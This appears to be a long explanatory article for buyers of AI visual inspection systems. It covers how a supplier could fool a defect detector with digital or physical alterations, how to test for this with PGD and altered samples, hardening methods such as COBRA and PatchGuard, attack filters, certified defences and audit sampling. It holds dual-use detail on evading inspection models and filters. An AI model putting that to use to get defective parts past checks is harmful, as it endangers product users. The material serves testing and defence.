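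Several 2026 papers suggest that the first problem is still accuracy on parts that nobody has tampered with. *VitaTouch* (2026), which adds touch sensing to a vision-language model, states that leading models still fall short of what industrial inspection requires. Efe and Temizel tested AnomalyCLIP, a detector built on a vision-language model, which had not been trained on pictures of the product. It did little better than chance on assembly faults even before they altered anything.

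Low resolution is part of the problem. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that most of these models first shrink the image to 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels. If the camera delivers 640 × 640, a scratch two pixels wide shrinks to about one pixel at the larger size and 0.7 at the smaller. The scratch can be lost before the model processes the image, so the supplier doesn't have to hide it. The buyer can avoid this by cutting the image into tiles and submitting each at full resolution, although each extra tile adds another chance of a false reject.

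The same paper warns that general-purpose models write fluent reports with wrong urgency ratings and references to procedures that don't exist. A convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the decision is right. The buyer should count escapes for these models exactly as for any other, with a fixed question and a fixed rule for turning the answer into pass or reject. Three additions to the test seem sensible:

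- Submit each picture several times, because the answer may vary.
- Include parts with printed words or labels, because the model can read them.
- If the buyer has the model file, use the probability that the model gives to the answer "reject" as the score for PGD.

If the model runs on another company's servers, the buyer usually can't compute a gradient and has to rely on the physical tests.

### A test procedure

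The tests below are ordered from the cheapest to the most realistic. Before starting, the buyer sets the threshold using ordinary parts and sets aside defective parts that weren't used to choose it. Some of these should have defects that are only just unacceptable, since a supplier would pick those. The buyer also writes down the pass criterion so that it can't be changed after a disappointing result.

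To test the digital worst case, the buyer runs PGD on pictures of defective parts only and counts how many pass inspection. The buyer should test both the usual budget of 2/255 and the physical budget it has worked out, changing only the areas that the supplier can alter unnoticed. If one step takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points take 200 seconds per picture, so 50 pictures take about three hours.

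The attack needs checking too, because a faulty one makes any model look safe. An attack that takes many steps should fool the model at least as often as one that takes a single step. The escape rate should also rise as the attack is allowed to make larger changes, and approach 100% when the allowed changes are extremely large. If either check fails, the attack is faulty, or something in the system is blocking the gradient without making the model harder to fool.

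An undefended model will probably do terribly at this stage, but that isn't a reason to discard it. The results show which defects need the smallest change to pass inspection, and those should come first in the later stages.

**Simulated capture.** Next, the buyer aims for changes that still fool the model when photographed. It uses the coarser cells from the physical budget, then randomly shifts, blurs and dims each altered picture within the range measured at its own station. For a fair test, the attack should be designed with these variations in mind. Khan and Krawczyk did this for random shifts of up to seven pixels by averaging the gradient over ten shifts at every step. The buyer should apply the same variations to the untouched defective pictures and some good ones, to measure the effect of ordinary degradation alone on its own parts.

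If many altered pictures passed in the first stage but few pass in this one, the main danger is someone with access to the picture files, and securing those files would help more than changing the model.

**Altered physical samples.** The buyer's staff or a laboratory it hires then alters real defective parts, staying within the limits on cost and appearance. The supplier shouldn't take part or learn which alterations were tried, since a list of the successful ones would save it most of the cost of developing an attack. The testers photograph each part in the real inspection station before and after the change. As a control, they put a meaningless mark of the same size on another group of defective parts. Every sample needs a permanent number on a face the camera doesn't see, and someone has to account for all the samples afterwards so that none ends up in a product.

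If the supplier could resubmit a rejected part, the test should account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 6% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the part has a 27% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

**The pass criterion.** For a cosmetic defect, the buyer can take the criterion from the supplier's finances. In the shaver example, an alteration that worked less than about 14% of the time lost the supplier money even if it cost nothing to apply. The buyer therefore wants to be confident that the true escape rate for altered parts is below 14.3%. At 95% confidence, that takes these sample sizes:

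| Altered parts that pass | Parts the buyer must test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 42 |
| 3 | 52 |

The buyer should choose one row before testing. If the buyer starts with 20 parts and adds more whenever one passes inspection, the model gets several chances to meet the criterion, so the confidence falls below 95%. The model must also meet the criterion for each combination of defect and alteration separately, because a supplier would use whichever works best.

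An invented set of results for 52 chassis with smudges shows how to read the stages together:

| Stage | Smudged chassis accepted (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 2 |
| Digital worst case, 2/255 | 50 |
| Simulated capture, physical budget | 14 |
| Physical samples, meaningless mark | 2 |
| Physical samples, designed pattern | 3 |

If the buyer settled on 52 parts beforehand, this model passes, although the first attack fooled it almost completely. The designed pattern got one more chassis accepted than the meaningless mark did, which could easily be chance. But the 14 acceptances under simulated capture suggest that a better printer or a more patient attacker might do better than the buyer's staff, so the physical test is worth repeating with another printing method.

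A limit based on profit isn't strict enough for a cracked bracket that could injure someone. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of altered cracks pass, the buyer would have to test 299 altered parts and catch every one, and few buyers will make that many. For such defects, it's more realistic to assume that some alteration will get past the camera and to add a second kind of measurement.

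A passing result applies only to the model, threshold and lighting that the buyer tested. Retraining the model changes its gradient and may introduce a new weakness, so the buyer should repeat at least the two software stages after each update.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document how secure and resilient an AI system is, and to record where its test results may stop being valid. Its 2025 guide to attacks, the source of the distinction between evasion and poisoning, also covers possible countermeasures and their limits. Neither document sets a pass mark for inspection models.

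The EU's AI Act is binding, but Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must give it an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail, such as adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify any particular attack, budget or escape rate. A buyer that builds an inspection system for its own use can count as the provider.

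Most systems that only sort parts would probably fall outside the high-risk class. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive, such as evaluating workers, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside body's approval under EU safety law. A system that checks the print on a shaver meets neither condition. Even a camera that inspects brake parts isn't, on an ordinary reading, a component of the car, although a buyer in a regulated industry should take legal advice on that. Using the inspection results to rate individual workers could put the same camera in the high-risk class. A buyer whose system isn't high-risk can still write similar duties into its contract with the model's supplier, and can specify the test and the highest acceptable escape rate.

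## Hardening the inspection model

A buyer whose model fails these tests can try to make it harder to fool. The best-studied method is *adversarial training*, which means training the model on pictures altered to fool it. Several research groups have used it to build anomaly detectors that withstand small digital changes much better than ordinary ones. But these detectors usually miss more defects in unaltered pictures, which hurts the buyer even if no supplier cheats.

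### One step of adversarial training

Training adjusts a model's weights, its learned numbers, to reduce the *loss*, which measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

θ stands for the weights, x for a training picture, y for its label (good or defective), δ for the change to the picture, and L for the loss. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which researchers usually carry out with PGD, and the minimum outside is the training.

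The two-pixel detector from the PGD example can illustrate one step. Its score was 0.47 + 0.04(p₁ − 100) − 0.03(p₂ − 150), with a threshold of 0.35 and a budget of two grey levels. Training can change the weights 0.47, 0.04 and −0.03.

1. The training program runs PGD on a picture of a defective part. As before, the pixels end up at 98 and 152, and the part passes with a score of 0.33.
2. The program works out how the altered picture's score depends on each weight. Per unit of increase, the first weight adds 1, the second adds 98 − 100 = −2, and the third adds 152 − 150 = 2.
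3. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score. With a step size of 0.005, the new weights are 0.475, 0.03 and −0.02.

The untouched part now scores 0.475, almost the same as before. But the worst change within the budget lowers the score only to 0.375, so the detector still rejects the part. Training on good parts moves the weights in the opposite direction, because PGD raises their scores and the update lowers them. The program runs PGD again for every batch of pictures, since each update changes which alterations work best.

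The example also suggests why hardened models miss more defects. The update made the score less sensitive to both pixels, so a real but faint flaw that brightens the first pixel by three levels now adds only 0.09 to the score, down from 0.12.

Training also takes longer. With ten PGD steps per picture, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. The finished model inspects parts as quickly as before.

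### Why anomaly detectors need artificial defects

An anomaly detector trains only on images of good parts, so there are no defective images to use for adversarial training. The training can still include attacks on the good images, but that teaches the detector to resist changes that raise the anomaly score, while a supplier wants to lower the score of a defective part.

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) added adversarial training to existing detectors. On MVTec AD, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, PatchCore reached an AUROC of only 14.3% under attack, and its AUROC on untouched pictures fell from 99.1% to 92.3%. DRAEM and GLASS, which already create artificial defects in training, reached 19.2% and 26.7% under attack, so artificial defects are not enough by themselves. Buyers should be sceptical of a vendor who offers to harden an existing detector just by adding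 adversarial training.

COBRA, the detector that Mirzaei and colleagues designed for this purpose, makes artificial defects by damaging pictures of good parts. A program picks at least two strong distortions at random and applies them in random order. It might scramble pieces of the picture, paste one area over another, or heavily blur the whole image.

Some distorted pictures could look like good parts, for example when the program rotates a picture of a round part. To find them, Mirzaei and colleagues train a small network to recognise which distortion the program applied. Training it to do this makes it learn features of the part. They record those features for all the good training pictures and estimate how common each combination is. A distorted picture counts as defective only if its features are less typical than those of about 95% of the good pictures. Otherwise the program distorts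 it again.

COBRA then learns to separate the two groups by pulling together different versions of the same picture, including the attacked version, and pushing each good picture away from its damaged copy. The usual version of this technique pushes every picture away from every other picture, so it also separates pictures of good parts from each other and can narrow the gap between good and defective. At inspection, a part gets a high anomaly score if its features differ greatly from those of the most similar good training picture.

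COBRA's performance depends on the artificial defects used to train it. Without them, its AUROC on MVTec AD was 57.6% on unaltered images and 10.8% under attack. With defects made by an existing cut-and-paste method, it reached 86.2% and 70.8%, close to its best result. With defects made by a rotation-based method, it reached only 12.9% under attack. A buyer can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple method of making defects, provided that those defects change the part's surface as real ones might.

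### What COBRA gains and loses

The full version of COBRA reached an AUROC of 89.1% on untouched MVTec AD pictures and 75.1% under attack, compared with 30.1% under attack for the best earlier hardened detector in the comparison. The attack, with a budget of 2/255 and 1,000 steps, was the same one that had brought undefended detectors below 10%. As before, the researchers altered good pictures as well as defective ones, so these figures exaggerate the damage a supplier could do with the same budget.

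The average hides large differences between products:

| Product | PatchCore, untouched | COBRA, untouched | COBRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Zipper | 99.4% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Metal nut | 100.0% | 96.8% | 78.1% |
| Capsule | 98.1% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Pill | 96.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| Screw | 98.1% | 74.2% | 36.4% |
| Carpet | 98.7% | 60.7% | 84.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 99.1% | 89.1% | 75.1% |

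COBRA lost only 4.5 points on pills under attack, but mainly because its detection of defective pills was already near chance. On screws, the attack still pushed COBRA below chance, possibly because a damaged thread takes up very little of the picture and COBRA is trained on much larger distortions. A buyer of small threaded parts should expect results closer to those for screws than to the average.

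The carpet row looks wrong. A worst-case attack can always leave a picture unchanged, so it should never raise the detector's AUROC, but here the AUROC rises by 24 points. Either someone entered the figures incorrectly or the attack failed on this category. If the two figures were swapped, the averages would be 90.7% without the attack and 73.5% with it, so the overall conclusion would still hold. But COBRA also scored better under attack on a set of handwritten digits (96.4% against 92.8%). That makes a problem with the attack more plausible, and a faulty attack could have inflated the attacked scores in other rows too.

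Some other checks are reassuring. On MVTec AD, a single-step attack left COBRA at 79.8%, so more steps did more damage, as they should. The strongest of the other attacks Mirzaei and colleagues tried brought it to 74.8%, almost the same as under PGD.

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, the researchers also trained COBRA on unaltered pictures only. Averaged over ten other data sets, its AUROC on untouched pictures was 84.1% with adversarial training and 90.7% without. Adversarial training therefore raised the share of pairs, each with one good and one defective picture, that the model ranked in the wrong order from 9.3% to 15.9%, an increase of about 70%. The ten sets include street scenes and everyday photographs, so the drop in AUROC for a particular factory part could be quite different.

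### PatchGuard and a method that needs few pictures

PatchGuard learns where defects are, which is closer to how a buyer thinks about them. Nafez and colleagues use a general-purpose image network to find the part in the picture, so that they distort the part and not the background. They then choose a tilted rectangle on it, 5% to 30% of the picture's width and height, and distort only the area inside. Because they know the rectangle's position, they can train the model to give each small patch of the picture its own anomaly score.

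The model is a *vision transformer*, a network in which each patch of a picture draws on information from the others. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks did less damage when each patch drew on many others rather than a few, and they added a training penalty for drawing on only a few. On MVTec AD, the penalty raised the AUROC under attack from 60.7% to 71.1%, while the AUROC on untouched pictures fell only from 89.3% to 88.1%.

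The attack on PatchGuard had a budget of 8/255, four times as large as that of the attack on COBRA, so trailing COBRA by four points under attack doesn't make PatchGuard the weaker detector. PatchGuard also did fairly well on VisA, another industrial test set, scoring 88.5% on untouched images and 74.3% on attacked ones. On a set of artificial texture defects, it scored 91.5% on untouched images but only 60.5% on attacked ones.

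Both detectors are trained from scratch on a full set of pictures of good products. Khan and Krawczyk leave the general-purpose network DINOv2 unchanged and add two defences around it. This makes their method attractive to a buyer with a new supplier.

One defence is to shift the picture by a few pixels. DINOv2 divides every picture into a fixed grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and an attack designed for that grid works less well when the squares fall elsewhere on the picture. The program therefore scores eight versions of the picture, seven of them shifted at random by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score at each position.

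The other defence corrects the features that DINOv2 extracts. Khan and Krawczyk train a small network to turn the features of a disturbed picture back into those of the original, and to leave the features of undisturbed pictures unchanged. They need only four good pictures as references, with noisy and attacked copies of each. They make the attacked copies using the network that predicts distances, which they had trained on 50 other good pictures, so the whole method still needs only 54.

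| Detector | Good pictures needed | Budget and steps of the attack | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | Full training set | 2/255, 1,000 steps | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PatchGuard | Full training set | 8/255, 1,000 steps | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Khan and Krawczyk | 4, plus 50 to generate attacks | 8/255, 20 steps | 97.7% | 76.2% |

Khan and Krawczyk's method has the best figures in the table, but it was also tested against the weakest search for attacks. In a further test, the attacker knew about both defences, so the attack averaged over random shifts, as in the simulated-capture test, and accounted for the network that corrects the features. The AUROC then fell to 67.1%. This may not be the worst case, because on VisA the attack designed with knowledge of the defences did slightly less damage than the one designed without it, which suggests that a better search would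 find more damaging attacks.

The shifts mainly helped to locate the defect. For the decision on the whole picture, correcting the features alone gave 78.4% under the simpler attack, better than both defences together. A buyer who needs only a pass or reject decision could leave out the shifts and avoid processing each picture eight times, but should first repeat the test with an attacker who knows the set-up.

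Khan and Krawczyk compare their method with the other two, but the comparison doesn't settle which is best. They report 68.3% for PatchGuard after 20 attack steps, while Nafez and colleagues report 71.1% after 1,000. A shorter attack shouldn't lower the score more, so the two figures probably come from differently trained models.

All these tests altered image files, and Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work. Shifting may help less against an altered part. An attack on single pixels depends on exactly where the grid falls, but a mark made of cells 1 mm wide, as in the shaver's physical budget, is much coarser and probably depends on it less.

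Buyers can adapt adversarial training to physical changes more directly, because the training program can search any budget. For the shaver chassis, it could search the physical budget worked out earlier and shift each picture by the measured positioning error. The hardened model would then have been trained on changes closer to those the supplier can make. Buyers can use the physical tests to check whether this helps on real parts.

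### The earlier experiments at Philips

Before these detectors existed, Anastasiou and colleagues tried to harden classifiers for two Philips products, the printed logo and a decorative shaver part. They ran ten attacks and compared adversarial training with four programs that clean the picture before the classifier receives it. One program compresses the file, another smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels, a third rounds brightness to fewer levels, and the fourth redraws the picture with fewer abrupt changes.

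Adversarial training did best on average, but neither it nor any cleaning program dealt adequately with every attack. Anastasiou and colleagues concluded that each data set and attack may need a different defence. This isn't very practical for a buyer, who won't be told which attack a supplier has chosen.

The experiment's settings limit how far its results apply to suppliers. The PGD attack could change each pixel by 30% of the range, or about 76 grey levels, which is 38 times the limit in COBRA's test. Another attack had a limit of 100%, so it could give any pixel any value, and the picture no longer had to show the part. One of the cleaning programs rounded brightness to 256 levels, but an ordinary camera picture already has only 256, so the program had little to change.

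The adversarial training was also simpler than COBRA's. Anastasiou and colleagues attacked the original classifier, then added the altered pictures to the training set. They seem to have tested the new classifier on pictures made to fool the original. An attacker who searched for the new classifier's weaknesses would probably have fooled it more often, which is why later methods repeat the attack throughout training.

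In inspection, a cleaning program that removes abrupt changes in brightness may also erase real defects, because a fine scratch is itself such a change. Buyers considering such a program should measure the escape rate on ordinary defects with the cleaning switched on.

### Filters that flag attacked pictures

A buyer can put a filter in front of the model to look for signs of an attack, instead of making the model itself sturdier. Anastasiou and colleagues trained a classifier that splits each category into an untouched and an attacked version. For the logo, this turns three categories (good, double print and interrupted print) into six. The classifier recognised PGD pictures well but did poorly against several attacks designed to find the smallest change that works, which leave less for a filter to detect.

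In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tested a filter on 1,194 pictures of the decorative shaver part, some of them attacked with PGD. They measured how much each picture resembled a plain white one, then had a program group the results without labels showing which pictures were attacked. The program separated attacked from unattacked pictures almost perfectly. However, people could also see the difference at a glance, so the result doesn't establish that the filter would catch a subtle attack.

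Another of their results is hard to believe. Two programs trained on labelled examples barely beat chance, with an AUROC of at most about 51%, on the same measurements that a grouping method separated perfectly without labels. Labels should make the task easier, so the evaluation probably contains a mistake.

In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues combined a filter with adversarial training for pictures of circuit boards. The filter is an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits a set of examples at random. An unusual example ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so the number of splits measures how odd a picture is. They trained the forest on the features of untouched pictures and discarded any later picture that it scored as odd.

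SHIELD-PCB describes a reasonable design for a filter but gives weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker. The system identifies components such as resistors and capacitors and doesn't look for defects. Ghosh and colleagues report high accuracy, but they calculated it after the filter had removed the suspicious pictures, and they don't report accuracy under attack with and without the filter. They also used only a one-step attack and acknowledge that sophisticated attacks could still succeed.

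The obvious test is an attack that takes the filter into account. If A(x) is the anomaly score and F(x) is the filter's score, with thresholds a and f, the attacker searches for a picture that makes

max(A(x) − a, F(x) − f)

as small as possible. If the result is below zero, the picture passes both. The filter therefore helps only to the extent that the pictures that fool the detector look odd to it. A buyer should ask for the escape rate under this combined search, since an attacker who ignores the filter is the easiest kind to catch.

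Filters also work better against edited image files than against altered parts. If a supplier alters a part's surface, the camera's photograph of it is genuine, with ordinary sensor noise and no trace of editing, so a filter trained on edited files is unlikely to flag it. A digital signature is a more direct defence against edited files, as long as the camera signs the picture before anyone can alter it.

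In production, a person should inspect any part whose picture the filter flags, because discarding the picture and letting the part through would be worse than having no filter. At 50,000 chassis a month, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of pictures would send that person about 500 chassis.

### Defences against patches

A patch attack concentrates a large change in one area, so adversarial training against faint changes across the whole image may not help. Many patch defences detect a suspicious area, such as one with unusually strong contrast, and blank it out before the model classifies the rest. This makes sense for a self-driving car, because the car still has to recognise the road sign under the sticker.

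Blanking out a suspicious area is usually a mistake in inspection, because the area may be the defect itself and the defective part would then pass. The system can instead reject the part or send it to a person, since a part with an unexplained patch isn't acceptable. An attacker who knows about a contrast check will use a fainter or more spread-out pattern, so the defense again depends on how much the attacker can physically alter the part.

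A buyer can also limit how much of the surface a patch can affect. Suppose a model divides the 60 × 40 mm face of the shaver chassis into 24 squares, each 10 mm wide, judges every square separately and rejects the chassis if it flags even one. A patch in one square can't affect the verdict on another. A patch no more than 10 mm across can touch at most four squares, so if the model would flag six squares for a long smear, it will still flag at least two wherever the supplier puts the patch.

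This is a simple *certified defence*, which comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Outside those limits, it could fail. A 5 mm scratch touches only a few squares, and one mark could affect all of those squares. The supplier could also add a second mark.

When the model judges squares separately, it can no longer recognise a fault that depends on the whole face, such as a well-printed logo in the wrong place. False rejects also add up across squares. Keeping them to 1% of chassis means each square can wrongly set off the alarm only about 0.04% of the time. This requires a higher threshold in every square, which lets more faint defects through.

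Most modern detectors don't have this kind of separation, because their networks combine information from across the picture. PatchGuard's training even encourages this mixing, which helped against faint changes but could let a strong mark influence the score of a distant defect. A buyer who expects patches should test for this by placing marks well away from the defect.

### Certified defences against small changes

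The buyer can get a similar guarantee against faint changes by proving a limit on how far they can move the score. After its training step, the two-pixel detector had weights of 0.03 and −0.02, so changing each pixel by two levels can't move the score by more than 2 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.10. The buyer can lower the threshold by that amount, from 0.35 to 0.25. Any part that would score above 0.35 unaltered will then still score above 0.25 after the change, and the detector will reject it.

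The lower threshold causes more false rejects. In the first threshold example, it rejects two of the five good chassis instead of one. In a large network, the score can change in far more complicated ways, and the provable limits on that change are usually much wider than the changes attackers achieve. A threshold low enough for the proof could then reject nearly everything.

Another approach builds the limit into the network. Mirzaei and colleagues include one such detector, OCSDF, in their comparison. Its score cannot change faster than the picture does. OCSDF did well on small pictures of handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 96.1% without an attack and 68.9% under attack. On MVTec AD, the figures were only 58.7% and 7.0%. The restriction left it barely able to detect industrial defects, and the guarantee was too weak to help against the attack.

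*Randomised smoothing* works with any model. The buyer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs them all through the model and takes the majority decision. If a share p of the copies passes, where p is above one half, and the noise has a typical size of σ per pixel, the decision can't change for any picture within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With noise of 15 grey levels and 99% of copies passing, R = 15 × 2.33 ≈ 35 levels. (In practice, p has to be a cautious estimate from the copies tested.) An accepted picture with this certificate can't be an altered version of one within that distance that the same procedure would have rejected.

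A certified distance of 35 levels is small. Changing 10,000 pixels by two levels each gives a distance of √10,000 × 2 = 200. The physical budget for the shaver, seven levels over 120,000 pixels, gives about 2,400, nearly 70 times the certified distance. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but hides faint scratches. Running 1,000 copies at 20 milliseconds each would also take 20 seconds per part, compared with half a second for the ordinary inspection.

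A certificate is therefore most useful when the attacker's limits are small and the buyer can measure them. A supplier altering its own parts has no reason to stay within a limit that the buyer chose because it could be certified.

### Whether to harden, and with what

A hardened model lets through fewer altered defects and more ordinary ones, so its value depends on how many defects the supplier alters. Let q be that share. If hardening raises the escape rate for ordinary defects by b and lowers it for altered ones by g, it reduces escapes overall only if

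q × g > (1 − q) × b.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the buyer sets both models to reject 1% of good parts. The ordinary model lets through 5% of ordinary defects and 50% of altered ones, while the hardened model lets through 15% and 25%. Then b is 10 points, g is 25 points, and the hardened model lets fewer defective parts through only if the supplier alters more than 29% of them. A buyer with no sign of cheating would probably do better with the ordinary model.

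Running both models and rejecting a part if either rejects it avoids most of this dilemma. With the same figures, at most 5% of ordinary defects and 25% of altered ones would escape, even if the supplier designed its alterations to fool both models. The false reject rate would rise to at most 2%, or 970 of the 48,500 good chassis in a month, instead of 485 with one model. A person who checks the parts on which the models disagree can save many of those chassis. These checks also give the buyer an early warning, because ordinary defects that only the hardened model rejects should be fairly rare, so a sudden rise in such defects is worth investigating.

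None of these defences helps when a supplier has hidden the defect from the camera altogether. The table therefore matches each one to a particular threat:

| Defence | Main cost | Threat it meets | What an attacker who knows of it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with artificial defects (COBRA, PatchGuard) | More ordinary escapes, slower training | Faint changes within the training budget | Search for the new model's weaknesses, or exceed the budget |
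| Shifted pictures and corrected features (Khan and Krawczyk) | Eight passes per picture | Faint changes to image files, when good pictures are scarce | Average over the shifts and include the correction in the search |
| Cleaning the picture | May erase fine defects | Some digital attacks | Design a change that survives the cleaning |
| Filter for attacked pictures | Hand inspection of flagged parts | Edited files that look unusual | Search for a picture that passes both filter and detector |
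| Rejecting parts with suspicious patches | More false rejects | Bold marks on a plain surface | Use a fainter or more spread-out pattern |
| Judging areas separately | Misses faults of the whole face, more faint escapes | One mark of limited size | Add more marks, or target small defects |
| Randomised smoothing | Many passes per picture, faint defects lost in noise | Changes within a small, proven distance | Make a larger change |
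| Ordinary and hardened models together | Up to twice the false rejects | Faint changes, without extra ordinary escapes | Fool both models at once |

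## Re-inspecting a random sample of accepted parts

Because none of these defences stops every attack, the buyer also needs *audit sampling*, which means re-inspecting a random sample of accepted parts by a method independent of the inspection model. The audit can catch a defective part however the supplier fooled the model, because the part still has the defect. It also measures the quality of the parts the supplier is delivering now.

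### Measuring something the alteration leaves alone

An audit is independent only if it measures a property that the supplier's alteration doesn't change. In the melamine case, a second nitrogen test at another laboratory would have given the same wrong result. A second camera with the same lamps and a similar detector has the same problem.

A person with a lamp and a magnifier is often the cheapest auditor. According to Lumafield's *Study Reveals 62% of Manufacturers Believe Tariffs and Trade Barriers Threaten Quality* (2026), a survey of more than 200 quality decision-makers in the US and Canada, 77% of organisations still rely on manual visual inspection. Most respondents put the labour cost at $25 to $34 an hour. At one minute per part, re-inspecting 200 parts would take three hours and 20 minutes and cost about $83 to $113. (Lumafield sells X-ray scanners, so it has an interest in making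 manual inspection look outdated.)

Inspectors can tilt the part, wipe it and run a fingernail over it, so a faint pattern designed to fool one camera is unlikely to fool them. But a crack that has been filled and painted can fool a person too.

Photographing the part again under different light is quicker, but it still checks only the surface. Scratches that an overhead lamp washes out cast shadows under a low lamp, and a pattern designed to fool the detector under the usual lighting may stop working. A person should judge the new picture, because another detector may have the same weakness as the first.

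*X-ray computed tomography* (CT) inspects the inside of a part. A computer combines X-ray pictures taken from many angles into a three-dimensional map of how strongly each point absorbs X-rays. A thin coating barely changes that map, so voids, thin walls and missing pieces still show up. Lumafield (2026) advertises a production-line scanner that takes as little as ten seconds per part, which would be about 33 minutes for 200 parts. Other uses are much slower. Eaton, a maker of vehicle parts and a Lumafield customer, used to spend four days cutting open an electrical connector to check how its pieces fitted together. Metrology News reported that CT took an eighth of the time, which is still half a day. A buyer should therefore time the scan and analysis of its own part before planning an audit around the ten-second figure.

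Lumafield has also compared batteries by scanning more than 1,000 lithium-ion cells from ten brands, as Froese (2025) reported in *New study shows battery variations, underscoring the value of verification*. Nearly 8% of the low-cost or counterfeit cells had negative anode overhang, a dangerous fault in which one electrode doesn't extend far enough past the other and the cell may short-circuit. None of the 300 cells from Murata, Samsung and Panasonic had it. The fault is inside a metal can, so no camera could have found it, however good the inspection model. Lumafield profits from findings like this one, and ten brands can't represent the whole market.

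Electrical tests suit parts that carry current. They're fast and can expose a worn chip or a connector pin made of the wrong alloy, even if it looks normal, but a cracked plastic housing can pass every one of them.

Destructive tests give the most direct evidence of strength and material. The auditor pulls a part until it breaks, cuts it open or dissolves a piece to identify the metal. The loss hardly matters for cheap parts, since 299 of the €0.80 brackets cost €239. The buyer may be able to spare only a few expensive parts, but that is enough to reveal a change that affects every part, such as a cheaper alloy. Such changes are a realistic worry, as 54% of respondents in Lumafield's survey said suppliers had lowered product quality to offset tariffs. However, a small sample can easily miss rare defects. If 1% of parts are defective, 30 tests have only a 26% chance of including one.

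| Audit method | Good at finding | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Person with lamp and magnifier | Visible defects under a pattern aimed at the model | Well-covered cracks and anything internal |
| Photograph under different light | Scratches, dents and patterns designed for one lighting angle | Well-covered cracks and anything internal |
| X-ray CT | Voids, thin walls, missing or misplaced pieces | Very fine cracks, materials of similar density, printing flaws |
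| Electrical test | Worn chips, bad joints, wrong conductors | Faults that don't affect the current |
| Destructive test | Weak parts, wrong materials | Rare defects, if the sample is small |

Re-inspection by a person is enough for the print on a shaver chassis, because what matters is how it looks to people. A bracket that could have a filled crack needs an X-ray or a pull test.

### How many parts to re-inspect

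The sample size depends on p, the share of accepted parts that are defective, and on the *audit sensitivity*, s, the probability that auditing a defective part reveals that it is defective.

If the buyer picks one accepted part at random, the chance that it is defective and that the audit recognises it is p × s. The chance that n parts produce no finding at all is (1 − ps)ⁿ. To have a confidence C of finding at least one defect, the buyer needs this to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

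n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps),

rounded up to a whole part. With p = 1%, a perfect audit and 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the buyer needs 299 parts. With a sensitivity of 90%, it needs 332.

| Audit sensitivity | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 66 | 332 | 3,328 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 5% | 1,197 | 5,990 | 59,914 |

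The bottom row shows the effect of choosing the wrong measurement. If the alteration fools the audit almost as well as it fools the model, no affordable sample is large enough to compensate. A slightly imperfect audit matters much less, because lowering sensitivity from 100% to 90% increases the required sample by only about a tenth.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the defect rate when an audit finds no defects. If an audit of 299 parts finds none, and it reliably catches every defect in the parts it checks, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted parts are defective, though some may still be.

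Buyers can easily overestimate s, the inspector's sensitivity, because the audit examines only parts the model has accepted. Suppose 90 out of every 100 defects are bold and ten are faint. An inspector who finds all the bold ones and four of the faint ones has a sensitivity of 94%, which gives a sample size of 318 at p = 1%. But if the model already rejects all the bold defects, only faint ones reach the audit, where the inspector's sensitivity is 40%, so the sample size has to be 748.

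The formula assumes the lot is much larger than the sample. In a small lot, each sound part the auditor removes makes the next one slightly more likely to be defective, so the auditor can inspect fewer parts. For a lot of 500 with five defective parts, a sample of about 225 is enough, instead of 299.

### A worked lot of 5,000 parts

Suppose a supplier submits 5,000 parts, 50 of them defective. For simplicity, assume that the model never rejects a good part and that re-inspection is always correct. A model that works normally catches 95% of the defects, and one that the supplier has fooled catches 20%. The buyer re-inspects 200 accepted parts.

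| | Model works | Model fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts rejected (average) | 47.5 | 10 |
| Defective parts accepted (average) | 2.5 | 40 |
| Defective share of accepted parts | 0.05% | 0.80% |
| Chance that the audit finds at least one | 10% | 80% |

A buyer who raised the alarm at the first defect would miss one fooled lot in five and wrongly suspect one ordinary lot in ten. Combining lots reduces both errors. Over five lots, the buyer re-inspects 1,000 parts and should find an average of 0.5 defects if the model works and 8 if it has been fooled. If the buyer raises the alarm at the third defect, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% and the chance of detecting a fooled model is about 98.6%.

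Combining lots delays the result. A supplier that delivers 50,000 parts a month sends ten such lots, so the buyer gets a combined result every two weeks. With 24 results a year and a 1.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the buyer should expect roughly one false alarm every three years from a supplier that has done nothing wrong.

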